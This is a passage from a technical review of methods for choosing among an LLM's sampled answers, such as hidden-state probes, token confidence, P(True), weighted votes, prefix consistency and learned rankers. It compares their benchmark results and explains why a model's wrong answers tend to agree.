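They average these differences over 10,000 correct responses to get a "success" state $V_{\text{succ}}$, and over 10,000 incorrect ones to get a "failure" state. The responses come from older AIME competitions and the harder MATH problems. To label a new response, CLUE checks which of the two averages is closer. To choose among samples, it uses only the distance to the success state, averaged over the $L$ layers:

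$$d=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left\lVert \Delta h^{(l)}-V_{\text{succ}}^{(l)}\right\rVert_2$$

Samples with smaller distances rank higher. The system can return the closest sample or take a vote among the closest 16. The table shows percent accuracy with 64 samples per question.

| Model and benchmark | Random pick | Vote of all 64 | Closest sample | Vote of closest 16 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
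| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 45.0 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 76.7 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 35.0 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 63.3 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, GPQA | 41.9 | 44.4 | 46.5 | 44.4 | 83.8 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| Polaris-4B, GPQA | 55.2 | 56.6 | 52.5 | 59.6 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
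| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 54.9 | 61.1 | 56.6 | 62.6 | 94.9 |

The closest sample beat the full vote in four of the nine rows, tied in two and lost in three. A vote among the closest 16 samples beat the full vote in seven rows and tied in two. As with DeepConf, the score was more useful for removing weak samples than for picking the best one.

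The improvements on AIME look large as percentages because the test has only 30 problems. The biggest, from 56.7% to 70.0%, is four more problems solved, and most of the others are just one more. For Polaris-4B on GPQA, the closest sample was right less often than a random pick, but the difference is only about five questions out of 198 and could easily be due to chance.

CLUE's accuracy at labeling individual responses is even less informative about selection. It labeled 81.1% of Polaris-4B's AIME 2024 responses correctly, but calling every response correct would have scored about 79%. The balanced set of past responses doesn't control for difficulty either. Easy problems probably supplied most of the successes and hard problems most of the failures, so the two averages may partly separate easy problems from hard ones.

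### Answers that rank first but never appear

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model's hidden states contain facts that its outputs don't reveal. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a method of scoring answers. The degree of knowledge, $K$, is the score's within-question discrimination, meaning how well it ranks correct answers to the question above plausible wrong ones. A model has hidden knowledge if, over a set of facts, a score based on its internal computations ranks answers better than every score based on its token probabilities.

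One study compared a linear probe with three scores based on the model's outputs: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). It put about 1,700 factual questions on authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers to three models and sampled 1,000 answers to each question.

The probe's training set consisted mostly of questions the model could answer. Each correct example was a greedy answer, and each incorrect one was a high-temperature sample for the same question. Because both came from the same question, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing easy questions. It could still have learned to favor more probable answers, since greedy answers are more probable, but it ranked answers better than ranking by probability did.

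The probe had the highest average $K$ for all three models and all four kinds of question, and P(True) was always second. The probe's relative lead over P(True) averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

One question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. P(True) was 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses", the reference answer, and "BMW Group". The probe scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.465, "Volvo" at 0.080 and every wrong answer lower, but "Volvo Buses" was not among the 1,000 samples.

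On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer by hand whenever it was missing. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the added answer above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

These cases are the best evidence that activations can identify answers the outputs miss, but a selector can't help in them because the model never sampled the right answer. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of choosing from the 1,000 samples.

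| Selector | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Ceiling | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe beat the vote for every model, by 1.7 points on average. It recovered about 34% of the gain available between a random pick and the ceiling, compared with 28% for the vote. If the reference answer had always been among the candidates, the probe would have reached 32.0%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from lucky guesses, since a model with 1,000 tries can produce a right answer without anything in its hidden states indicating that it is right.

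Gemma had the most hidden knowledge by this definition but gained the least from selection, which depends only on the top-scoring answer.

### When a probe only matches the vote

Xi and colleagues tested selection with newer reasoning models and got a less favorable result. They trained a probe on about 10,000 TriviaQA responses from each of two models, then drew 32 samples per question on TriviaQA and three other benchmarks.

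| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B: probe | Vote | Ceiling | Ministral-3-8B: probe | Vote | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.8% | 84.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 31.5% | 30.6% | 44.7% | 23.1% | 23.7% | 36.3% |
| NQ-open | 45.8% | 49.2% | 69.5% | 40.6% | 40.5% | 63.1% |
| SimpleQA | 7.4% | 7.7% | 24.6% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 26.2% |

The probe beat the vote in three of the eight comparisons and lost the other five, and the vote averaged about half a point higher for each model. The vote had a slight handicap because it matched answers by their text, so it could count two phrasings of the right answer separately.

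The near tie occurs because the probe and the answer counts rank samples about equally well. For Qwen, answer frequency had a within-question AUROC of 0.637, close to the probe's 0.650. For Ministral, frequency did better, at 0.669 against the probe's 0.637. Xi and colleagues point out that *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) had already found internal states to be weak at picking the correct answer from a model's own samples.

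*Inside-Out* also took its questions from EntityQuestions, and there the probe did beat the vote. That probe was trained on the same four kinds of question it was tested on, and on pairs of answers to the same question. Xi and colleagues trained their probe on a different benchmark, without such pairs. *Inside-Out* also used older models and many more samples. Any of these differences could explain its better result, and neither study separates their effects.

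A probe may be able to detect more in long mathematical reasoning. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) trained a scorer on the hidden states at each reasoning step and applied it to 256 responses per problem from a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, the scorer ranked correct responses above incorrect ones for the same problem more often than token confidence did, even when it saw only part of the reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that hidden states early in the reasoning could separate two answers to the same question, though they added little across questions once the researcher accounted for difficulty.

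### Errors a probe misses

A probe is most valuable when it disagrees with a common wrong answer, but Xi and colleagues found that theirs often doesn't. They tested a probe trained on MMLU by asking Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions from that benchmark with the options in four orders, then grouped the questions by how the model's majority answer behaved.

| Majority answer | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Average probe score |
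|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in every order | 98.7% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Changes with the order | 42.0% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Same wrong answer in every order | 4.4% | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The probe's scores were less overconfident than the model's stated confidence, but they were still higher for consistent errors than for unstable answers, even though the unstable answers were right nearly ten times as often. The probe seems to have partly learned how consistently the model gives an answer. If so, it would tend to favor the majority answer on questions where that answer is wrong. But these averages compare different questions, so they don't show how the probe would rank a rare correct sample against the usual wrong one on the same question.

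The errors a probe misses also depend on how it was trained. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, restarted wrong solutions from many intermediate points to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. In some solutions, the model could do so until a particular step but almost never afterward. In others, it could do so from every point they checked. With an eight-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on final correctness gave a score of at least 0.5 to 81% of the first kind of solution and 47% of the second.

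A second probe on the same layers was trained on how often the restarted solutions succeeded. In comparisons between a solution with a fatal step and one that was still recoverable, the first probe scored the fatal one higher 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time. The probes also differed in design, so the training labels may not explain the whole reversal. But the result shows that hidden states don't contain one fixed correctness score that every probe recovers.

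It is also unclear how much of a probe's score requires hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues' first probe had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for simple features of the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a gain of about three points or less over features of the prompt.

### Teaching the model to state the probe's score

Many commercial services return only text, so their users can't run a probe. Xi and colleagues therefore used their probe to train the model's stated confidence. They sampled 20 responses to each training question and replaced the confidence stated in each one with the probe's score. For example, the model wrongly named York as a European City of Culture with a confidence of 85, which they replaced with 66. A second model then rejected responses whose wording no longer fit the new score, such as those with "definitely"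 next to a score of 35. They fine-tuned the base version of the answering model on the remaining responses.

On the three benchmarks not used in training, Qwen's average calibration error fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Correcting the original scores with a curve fitted on TriviaQA reduced it only to 0.274. Fine-tuning without the probe's scores left it at 0.522, so the improvement came from the probe.

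Xi and colleagues found that the probe's scores can improve calibration without showing which response to a question is better. When they gave every response the average score for its question, calibration error fell further, to 0.099 for Qwen and from 0.140 to 0.089 for Ministral.

The trained confidence was no better than the probe at picking a single answer. With 16 samples per TriviaQA question, returning the most confident response scored 77.8%, a plain vote scored 78.6% and a confidence-weighted vote scored 79.1%. The weighted vote's half-point lead over the plain vote could be due to chance, since the interval runs from −0.1 to 1.0 points.

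### Moving to new tasks

A selector that needs labels is most useful if it also works on questions nobody has labeled. Xi and colleagues' probe for Qwen ranked samples much less well as the questions differed more from its training data. Its within-question AUROC was 0.743 on TriviaQA, 0.700 on EntityQuestions, 0.587 on NQ-open and 0.561 on SimpleQA. Samples from NQ-open and SimpleQA may also be harder to rank for other reasons, since Ministral's scores followed the same pattern and answer frequency was also weak on those two datasets.

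On MATH-500, the same trivia probe had a high calibration error of 0.398 but an AUROC of 0.864 over all responses. That AUROC pools responses to different problems, and the model was right 94% of the time, so it doesn't show that a probe trained on trivia can choose between solutions to one problem.

CLUE gives more direct evidence, because its success state came from mathematics and GPQA covers other sciences. On GPQA, a vote among the 16 samples closest to that state gained 0, 3.0 and 1.5 points over the full vote for the three models. The single closest sample did worse than the full vote for two of them.

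Liang and colleagues also suggest that the method works better on models trained by reinforcement learning than on models trained to imitate correct solutions, because only reinforcement learning teaches models from their own failures. In a test on AIME 2024, the states of two imitation-trained models barely improved on the vote or did worse, while the states of reinforcement-trained models helped even when those models processed another model's solutions. But the test covered only four models and 30 problems, and some of the differences were a single problem. In the main results, DeepSeek-8B gained from CLUE even though it learned by imitation.

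Changing the sampling settings can also require a new probe. When Xi and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5, the hidden states shifted, so they chose their probes again. The best layer changed for Ministral.

### Scores that need no labels

Contrast-consistent search tries to avoid labels by using logic instead. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turn a yes-or-no question into two texts, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no", and record the hidden states for both. Exactly one of the texts is true, so a probe $p$ that detects truth should give them probabilities that add up to 1. Training minimizes

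$$\big(p(x^+)-[1-p(x^-)]\big)^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. The second pushes one of them toward zero, because otherwise the probe could satisfy the first term by always giving 0.5 for both. On average over six models and ten datasets, the method was about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that properties other than truth also fit these conditions. For any yes-or-no property of a question, let $f$ be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. A probe with $p(x^+)=f$ and $p(x^-)=1-f$ makes both terms zero. The method therefore finds whichever of these properties is most prominent in the activations. When Farquhar and colleagues added either "banana" or "shed" at random to questions about movie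 reviews, the probes mostly learned which word was present instead of whether the review was positive.

The same objection applies to choosing among samples. A developer could ask the model whether each sampled answer is correct and build a pair of texts, one with the reply "yes" and one with "no". A probe that detected long answers, or answers the model gives often, would satisfy the training objective perfectly. A probe that detected frequent answers would act as a majority vote that takes more computation. A probe that satisfies the objective perfectly also still does so if its "true" and "false" labels are swapped, so the developer needs outside information to know whether high or low scores indicate correct answers.

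Geometric scores avoid training altogether. Tang and Yang (2025) proposed stable rank, which Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, describe and use as a baseline. It takes the matrix $H$ of hidden states for all tokens in a response and measures how evenly they spread over different directions:

$$\text{SR}(H)=\frac{\lVert H\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H\rVert_2^2}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

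Here the $\sigma_i$ are the matrix's singular values, which give its extent in each direction, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. Stable rank is 1 if all the hidden states lie along one line, 1.22 if the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, and 3 if there are three equal singular values. Tang and Yang observed that better responses tend to have a higher stable rank, so the selector returns the response with the highest value.

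The formula for stable rank doesn't include correctness, so only experiments can establish a link between the two, and that link could differ between tasks. Length is one possible confounder, because a longer response has more hidden states to spread out. Marina and colleagues used samples from Llama-3.1-8B to compare stable rank with a small ranker trained on labeled answers. The ranker used features such as how often an answer occurred and how similar the reasoning behind it was. It beat stable rank on both sets of factual questions at every sample size they tested.

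## Which signal chooses best on the same samples?

Stable rank and the learned ranker chose from the same samples, so the ranker's lead can't come from easier questions or a better model. Few comparisons between signals use the same samples. In those that do, no signal works best for every model, and a confidence-weighted vote usually returns the same answer as a plain one. When weighting helps, the gain is typically about one percentage point. Larger gains have come from a ranker trained on labeled answers to similar questions.

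### Why separate results can't be ranked

SWIFT gained 15 points on MATH over a single sample, while DeepConf's best filter gained 1.5 points over a plain vote. These figures don't show which signal is better, because a single sample is much easier to beat than a vote. The studies also used different models and questions.

The same signal can raise or lower accuracy on the same samples, depending on how it is used. When Zhou and colleagues weighted a vote among 256 responses by self-certainty rank, accuracy rose from 78.71% to 79.63%, but returning the single most self-certain response lowered it to 73.85%. A fair comparison of signals therefore has to use the same selection rule as well as the same samples.

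### How weights change a vote

The theory of weighted votes is older than language models. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, analyze a rule that Nitzan and Paroush derived in 1982. Suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely to be right, and the voters make their errors independently. If voter $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, the best weight for that vote is the log-odds of being right:

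$$w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favor by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the voter is right, and each vote against divides the odds by that voter's factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum in which each voter has weight $\ln(p_i/(1-p_i))$. A voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so one 90% voter outweighs two 70% voters but not three. A voter who is right half the time gets zero weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

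Raw confidence scores are too similar to work well as weights. A score of 0.95 is only 1.06 times as large as 0.90, but its log-odds are 1.34 times as large. However, log-odds magnify overconfidence. One sample with a score of 0.999 outweighs three with 0.90, which is a serious problem if the model gives such scores to wrong answers.

Samples from one model also violate the rule's assumptions. They often share the same misconception, there may be many answers, and nobody knows each sample's chance of being right. Berend and Kontorovich point out that no rule is best for all possible accuracies once those accuracies have to be estimated.

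Whatever the weights are, simple arithmetic limits what they can do. Suppose $n_a$ samples give the minority answer and $n_b$ give the majority answer, with average weights $\bar w_a$ and $\bar w_b$. The minority answer wins only if

$$\frac{\bar w_a}{\bar w_b}>\frac{n_b}{n_a}.$$

To overturn a vote of 5 to 3, the minority's average weight must be more than 1.67 times the majority's, and to overturn 6 to 2 it must be more than 3 times. With log-odds weights, three samples scored at 0.90 would beat the other five only if those five averaged below about 0.79. Ranks spread the weights more than most raw scores do. If eight samples are weighted from 1 to 8 by rank, the top three total 21 and the other five total 15, so the top three can overturn a 5 to 3 vote. The top two total 15 and the other six total 21, so ranks can never overturn a 6 to 2 vote.

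### 280 comparisons with a plain vote

Althoubi drew eight samples for each of 1,171 questions from MATH-500, AIME, AMC (another mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Four of the eight models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each counted once with reasoning mode on and once with it off. The other four were two Olmo-3 reasoning models and two Gemma-3 models without reasoning training. Six of the seven voting methods weighted votes by a single signal: a probe, token entropy, answer log-probability, response length, agreement, or the use of hedging words such as "maybe". The seventh used a learned mix of all six signals.

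None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark significantly improved on a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Some of this overlap is automatic, because the agreement signal weights each answer by its share of the votes. That keeps the most common answer in front, so this method could hardly change any choice. Even if all the changes came from the other six methods, they would have changed fewer than 2% of their choices.

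The learned mix didn't beat agreement alone on new benchmarks. Althoubi trained it on MATH-500. Averaged over the eight models, its AUROC was 0.0118 higher than that of agreement alone when the comparison included MATH-500, but 0.0003 lower on the other four benchmarks. These AUROCs pool answers to different questions, so they don't measure selection directly, but the mix also failed as a voting weight. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* reports a similar problem in a pilot with 100 questions. Its best single confidence method answered three more questions correctly than a plain vote, and two rules for combining methods did no better. Using the answer key to choose the right method for every question would have gained only six.

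The training also gave answer log-probability a positive coefficient in the mix when Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode was off (+0.129) and a negative one when it was on (−0.176). A more probable answer therefore got a higher score without reasoning and a lower score with it. The coefficient was negative for all four reasoning models and positive for three of the other four. Althoubi suggests that the reasoning settles on an answer before the model writes it, as Bahuguna also proposed, so a high probability shows only how firmly the model has settled.

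This reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each coefficient measures a signal's effect with the other five, including agreement, held fixed, so a signal with a negative coefficient could still pick correct answers on its own. Althoubi gives no uncertainty intervals for the coefficients. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B made only about 170 errors in 4,000 MATH-500 responses, and only 25 problems had two or more errors, so a few problems could determine the coefficient's sign. For Qwen3-32B, turning reasoning on made the coefficient more negative but didn't reverse it. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a signal keeps its meaning when the model's settings change.

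### How the signals rank shared samples

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) compares token probabilities and stated confidence on the same responses from five reasoning models. The models answered questions from three 2025 and 2026 mathematics competitions and a set of olympiad-level science problems. The table averages the within-question AUROC over these four benchmarks. "DeepConf tail" is confidence near the end of a response.

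| Model | Self-certainty | DeepConf tail | Written 0–100 | P(True) | Prefix consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.606 | 0.651 | 0.502 | 0.549 | 0.681 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.540 | 0.611 | 0.541 | 0.607 | 0.724 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 0.521 | 0.579 | 0.538 | 0.542 | 0.703 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 0.545 | 0.607 | 0.567 | 0.672 | 0.612 |
| Ministral3-14B | 0.357 | 0.383 | 0.501 | 0.460 | 0.720 |
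| Average | 0.514 | 0.566 | 0.530 | 0.566 | 0.688 |

Among the standard signals, DeepConf tail and P(True) tie on average, but each is clearly better for some models. For Ministral3-14B, both token-probability scores are usually higher for wrong responses than for right ones. Its self-certainty, for example, was below 0.5 on all four benchmarks. Reversing the score would help this model but hurt GPT-OSS-120B, so a developer needs some labeled answers to find out whether to reverse it for a given model.

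Prefix consistency, the researchers' own signal, measures how consistently a model reaches the same answer when it rewrites part of a response. The system cuts off the last quarter of a response, has the model write a new ending, and gives extra weight to an answer that appears both times. In every combination of model and benchmark, correct answers recurred more often than wrong ones. On the science problems, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 66.0% of its correct answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones.

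Iwase and colleagues prove that this difference can reverse a losing vote. With two possible answers, let $r_C$ and $r_W$ be the chances that the model repeats a correct and a wrong answer. With enough samples, the weighted vote finds the correct answer if its share of the original samples is above

$$\frac{r_W}{r_C+r_W}.$$

The two percentages above would give a threshold of about 25%, compared with 50% for a plain vote. This is only an illustration, because both percentages are averages over problems with many possible answers.

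Part of the high AUROC may reflect how common an answer is, since a common answer is more likely to appear again in a rewritten ending. But the vote already uses frequency, so frequency alone couldn't explain an improvement over it. Even counting the tokens used for the new endings, prefix consistency needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than a plain vote to get 99% of the way from single-sample accuracy to the level where the plain vote stops improving. However, it used more tokens than a plain vote with Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where the model's single samples were already 90% correct.

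### Why some studies find gains and others don't

Several studies report that weighting or filtering improves a vote, but Althoubi found no improvement. Statistical correction doesn't explain this result, because even without it only five of the 280 combinations had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

The larger problem is that each test had very little data. The weighted and plain votes differed in only 1,010 cases, an average of fewer than four per combination. Even if a method changed four answers and was right every time, there would be a one in 16 probability of doing as well by chance. Overall, the changes produced a net gain of roughly 0.2 percentage points, which is too small to matter much in practice but compatible with a small real benefit. Pooling the 1,010 cases can't settle whether the benefit is real, because the same problem may appear under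 several methods and models, so the cases may not be independent.

The number of samples isn't a good explanation for the difference in weighted-vote results, since Taubenfeld and colleagues found gains from P(True) with both five and ten samples, and Althoubi used eight. The number does matter for filtering, because the top 10% of eight samples is less than one sample. Althoubi didn't test filtering, so Althoubi's result doesn't conflict with DeepConf's gains, which came from dropping responses rather than weighting them.

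Differences between models explain some of the variation. Zhou and colleagues weighted votes by the rank of the logit gap over the last 500 tokens. The logit gap is the difference in log-probability between the first and twentieth most likely tokens. The table compares the gain over a plain vote with how well the logit gap ranked samples when measured over the last 1,000 tokens.

| Model | Within-question AUROC | Plain vote | Weighted vote |
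|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.683 | 75.43% | 76.45% |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.675 | 62.11% | 64.38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.652 | 79.63% | 81.31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.584 | 84.98% | 84.94% |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.533 | 91.39% | 91.49% |

The vote improved by at least a point for the three models whose AUROC was above 0.65 and barely changed for the other two. Those two also had the most accurate plain votes, which left less room to improve.

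But Althoubi tested the same two Qwen models and found no gain, so the type of model can't be the whole explanation. The choice of signal probably matters more. Althoubi's token-probability weights came from entropy and log-probability, and Zhou and colleagues found that both were close to chance at ranking Qwen's responses, while the logit gap was much better. Zhou and colleagues' gains may also be less secure than the averages suggest, because most of Qwen3-32B's gain came from AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.6%, or a little over one problem in 30.

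P(True) is also missing from Althoubi's votes. The study computed a similar score by asking each model to check its answer, but apparently used the probe to represent that family of signals. Its results therefore don't rule out the gains Taubenfeld and colleagues measured. But those gains came from 2024 models for which P(True) ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly. The average of 0.566 in the newer comparison suggests P(True) may help current reasoning models less.

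Training may change this. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two models with nearly the same single-sample accuracy. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained to separate right from wrong reasoning by its confidence. Weighting the vote by confidence consistently helped the second model more. A model trained with calibration rewards (RLCR) also gained little from the weighting.

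Tuning can also create a gain that doesn't transfer. Taubenfeld and colleagues used different questions to choose their weighting temperature and to test it, but both sets came from the same benchmarks. Their results are a fair guide for a developer who has labeled examples of the task, but provide little evidence about performance on a new task.

Some positive results come from comparisons that don't use the same samples. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence weighting improved a vote among 16 samples from GPT-4.1 nano on eight classification tasks. The model gave its confidence only in the weighted conditions. Asking for it may have changed the answers, so the weighting may not explain all of the improvement.

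### Learning to rank the answers

Marina and colleagues avoid relying on one signal by training a small ranker on labeled answers. It uses five features of each distinct answer:

- its length in characters
- its number of votes relative to the leading answer
- how close its meaning is to that of the other answers
- whether any step of the reasoning strays from the rest
- how many intermediate steps its responses share

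A separate embedding model with 22.7 million parameters converts the text to vectors for the last three. The ranker trains only on questions with both right and wrong answers, because the others have no right answer to rank above a wrong one.

With 99 samples from Llama-3.1-8B, the ranker was more accurate than a plain vote by a relative 6.8% on the factual questions of PopQA, 8.0% on HotpotQA and 3.6% on MATH-500. On PopQA, the ranker needed 18 samples to beat a plain vote over 99. It was more accurate than a vote weighted by P(True) for most sample sizes.

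The gains on factual questions may overstate how well the ranker recognizes correct answers. A plain vote counts different phrasings of the same answer separately, which comparing meanings can fix. The grading also accepts any answer that contains the reference answer, which could favor longer answers, and length was one of the two most useful features on both factual sets. Neither point explains the smaller gain in mathematics as easily. The ranker needs suitable training data, since its accuracy dropped substantially when Marina and colleagues trained it on factual questions and tested it on MATH-500.

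### Choosing a signal in practice

Limited access or compute often rules out a signal, however accurate it is. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) points out that token-probability methods need the model's distribution at every step. Measuring agreement among samples seems to take a lot of compute when a system needs only a confidence score. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found agreement about twice as informative as written confidence, but it took about ten times the compute. A system that selects among samples has already generated them, so the table counts only the compute needed beyond that.

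| Signal | Access required | Extra cost | Labels needed | Where it has helped | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (plain vote) | Final answers | Almost none | None | Mathematics, factual and multiple-choice questions | Returns a wrong answer if it is the most common |
| Token probabilities | Next-token distributions | Almost none | None, but useful for checking direction and tuning | Competition mathematics, code | Near chance for some models, reversed for others |
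| Written confidence | Text | A short reply per sample | None | Web search on hard questions | Scores bunch together near the top |
| P(True) | Probability of one token | A short prompt per sample | A few, to tune the weights | Mathematics and general reasoning with 2024 models | Below chance for Ministral3-14B |
| Probe on activations | Hidden states | Very little after training | Often thousands | Mathematics, facts similar to the training questions | Often only matches the vote, and weakens on new tasks |
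| Prefix consistency | Text, and the ability to continue a partial response | A new ending per sample | None | Competition mathematics, science problems | Can waste tokens when most samples are already right |
| Learned ranker | Text and an embedding model | Embedding the answers and reasoning | A labeled training set | Factual questions, some mathematics | Loses accuracy on a different kind of task |

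## Why do a model's wrong answers agree with each other?

A plain vote fails when the most common answer is wrong, and the other signals often favor that same answer. Samples often share errors because they all come from the same model reading the same question. If training left the model with a misconception, or the wording leads it to misread the question, most samples will repeat the mistake. Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of what the model tends to answer, but doesn't correct the mistake.

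### Independent samples with a shared error

Samples can agree on a mistake without influencing each other. If a model gives a particular wrong answer to a question with probability 0.7, about seven of ten samples will give that answer. The samples are independent for a given question, but they share a tendency toward the same error, which depends on the question.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this shared error on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to know exactly. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models. An error of 1 means that an estimate is ten times too high, and an error of −1 that it is ten times too low. They write the error of answer $k$ to question $j$ as

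$$e_{jk}=\mu+c_j+u_{jk}$$

where $\mu$ is the model's average error over all questions, $c_j$ is the additional error common to all its answers to question $j$, and $u_{jk}$ is particular to one answer. If $c_j$ has variance $A$ and $u_{jk}$ has average variance $B$, the average of $N$ answers has an expected squared error of

$$\mu^2+A+\frac{B}{N}.$$

More samples shrink only the last term. For the median model, the shared part $A$ made up 90.6% of the variance. Averaging 30 answers therefore reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the answers had been scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%. A standard formula for the effective number of independent answers gives the same picture:

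$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

When $N=30$ answers have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.906, they provide about as much information as 1.1 independent answers. Raising the sampling temperature changed the error of the average by about 1% at most. Voting has the same limit because, with many samples, it selects the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Some of the shared error follows a pattern. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which explained about 17% of the shared variance in the median model. Misreadings can also be systematic. *VakyArth* (2026), a benchmark of implied meaning in Indian languages, includes wrong options that give the literal meaning of a remark. When models answered these questions incorrectly, they chose the literal option 59.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected by chance.

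A model sometimes gives the same wrong answer after reasoning as it did before. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to answer immediately, and then again after reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, 26% of the initially wrong answers stayed the same after reasoning. On MuSR, a set of questions about narratives, 62% did. The model also had trouble judging between its own answers. When an answer from partway through its reasoning differed from the final one, it preferred the final one at least 95% of the time, even though it wasn't told which was which. When only the earlier answer was correct, it chose that answer 6.7% of the time on MMLU-Pro and never on MuSR.

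### The collision index

Althoubi measures how much a model's wrong answers cluster with the collision index, the probability that two wrong samples for the same question give the same wrong answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Suppose six wrong samples give three different answers, with counts of 4, 1 and 1. The index is $(4\times3)/(6\times5)=0.4$. It is 0 if all six answers differ and 1 if they are all the same. If the model also produces four correct samples, the correct answer ties with the most common wrong answer at 4 votes each. The correct answer would win 4 to 1 if the six wrong answers all differed, and lose 6 to 4 if they were all the same.

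A simpler measure is the share of wrong samples that give the most common wrong answer, but this share is high by chance when there are few samples. If three wrong samples were spread at random over three wrong options, the most common option would receive 63% of them on average, instead of 33%. The expected collision index would be one third, and would stay there with more samples.

Shen and Yao used the simpler measure on questions where a vote among 20 samples had failed. They found that the wrong samples often all gave the same answer, and that wrong answers agreed more in larger models and in reasoning models. But a vote is more likely to fail when wrong answers agree, so looking only at failed votes exaggerates how much they agree in general.

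### Errors repeated in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case. They call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 more samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing as that answer. A separate language model judged whether the greedy answer was correct.

They counted these errors in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a science dataset. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Resampling could therefore expose a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

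Tan and colleagues then tested whether several signals could distinguish errors from correct answers. The table shows the average AUROC over four models and both datasets. Semantic entropy measures how widely samples are spread across groups with different meanings.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.754 | 0.563 |
| P(True) | 0.788 | 0.664 |
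| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 |
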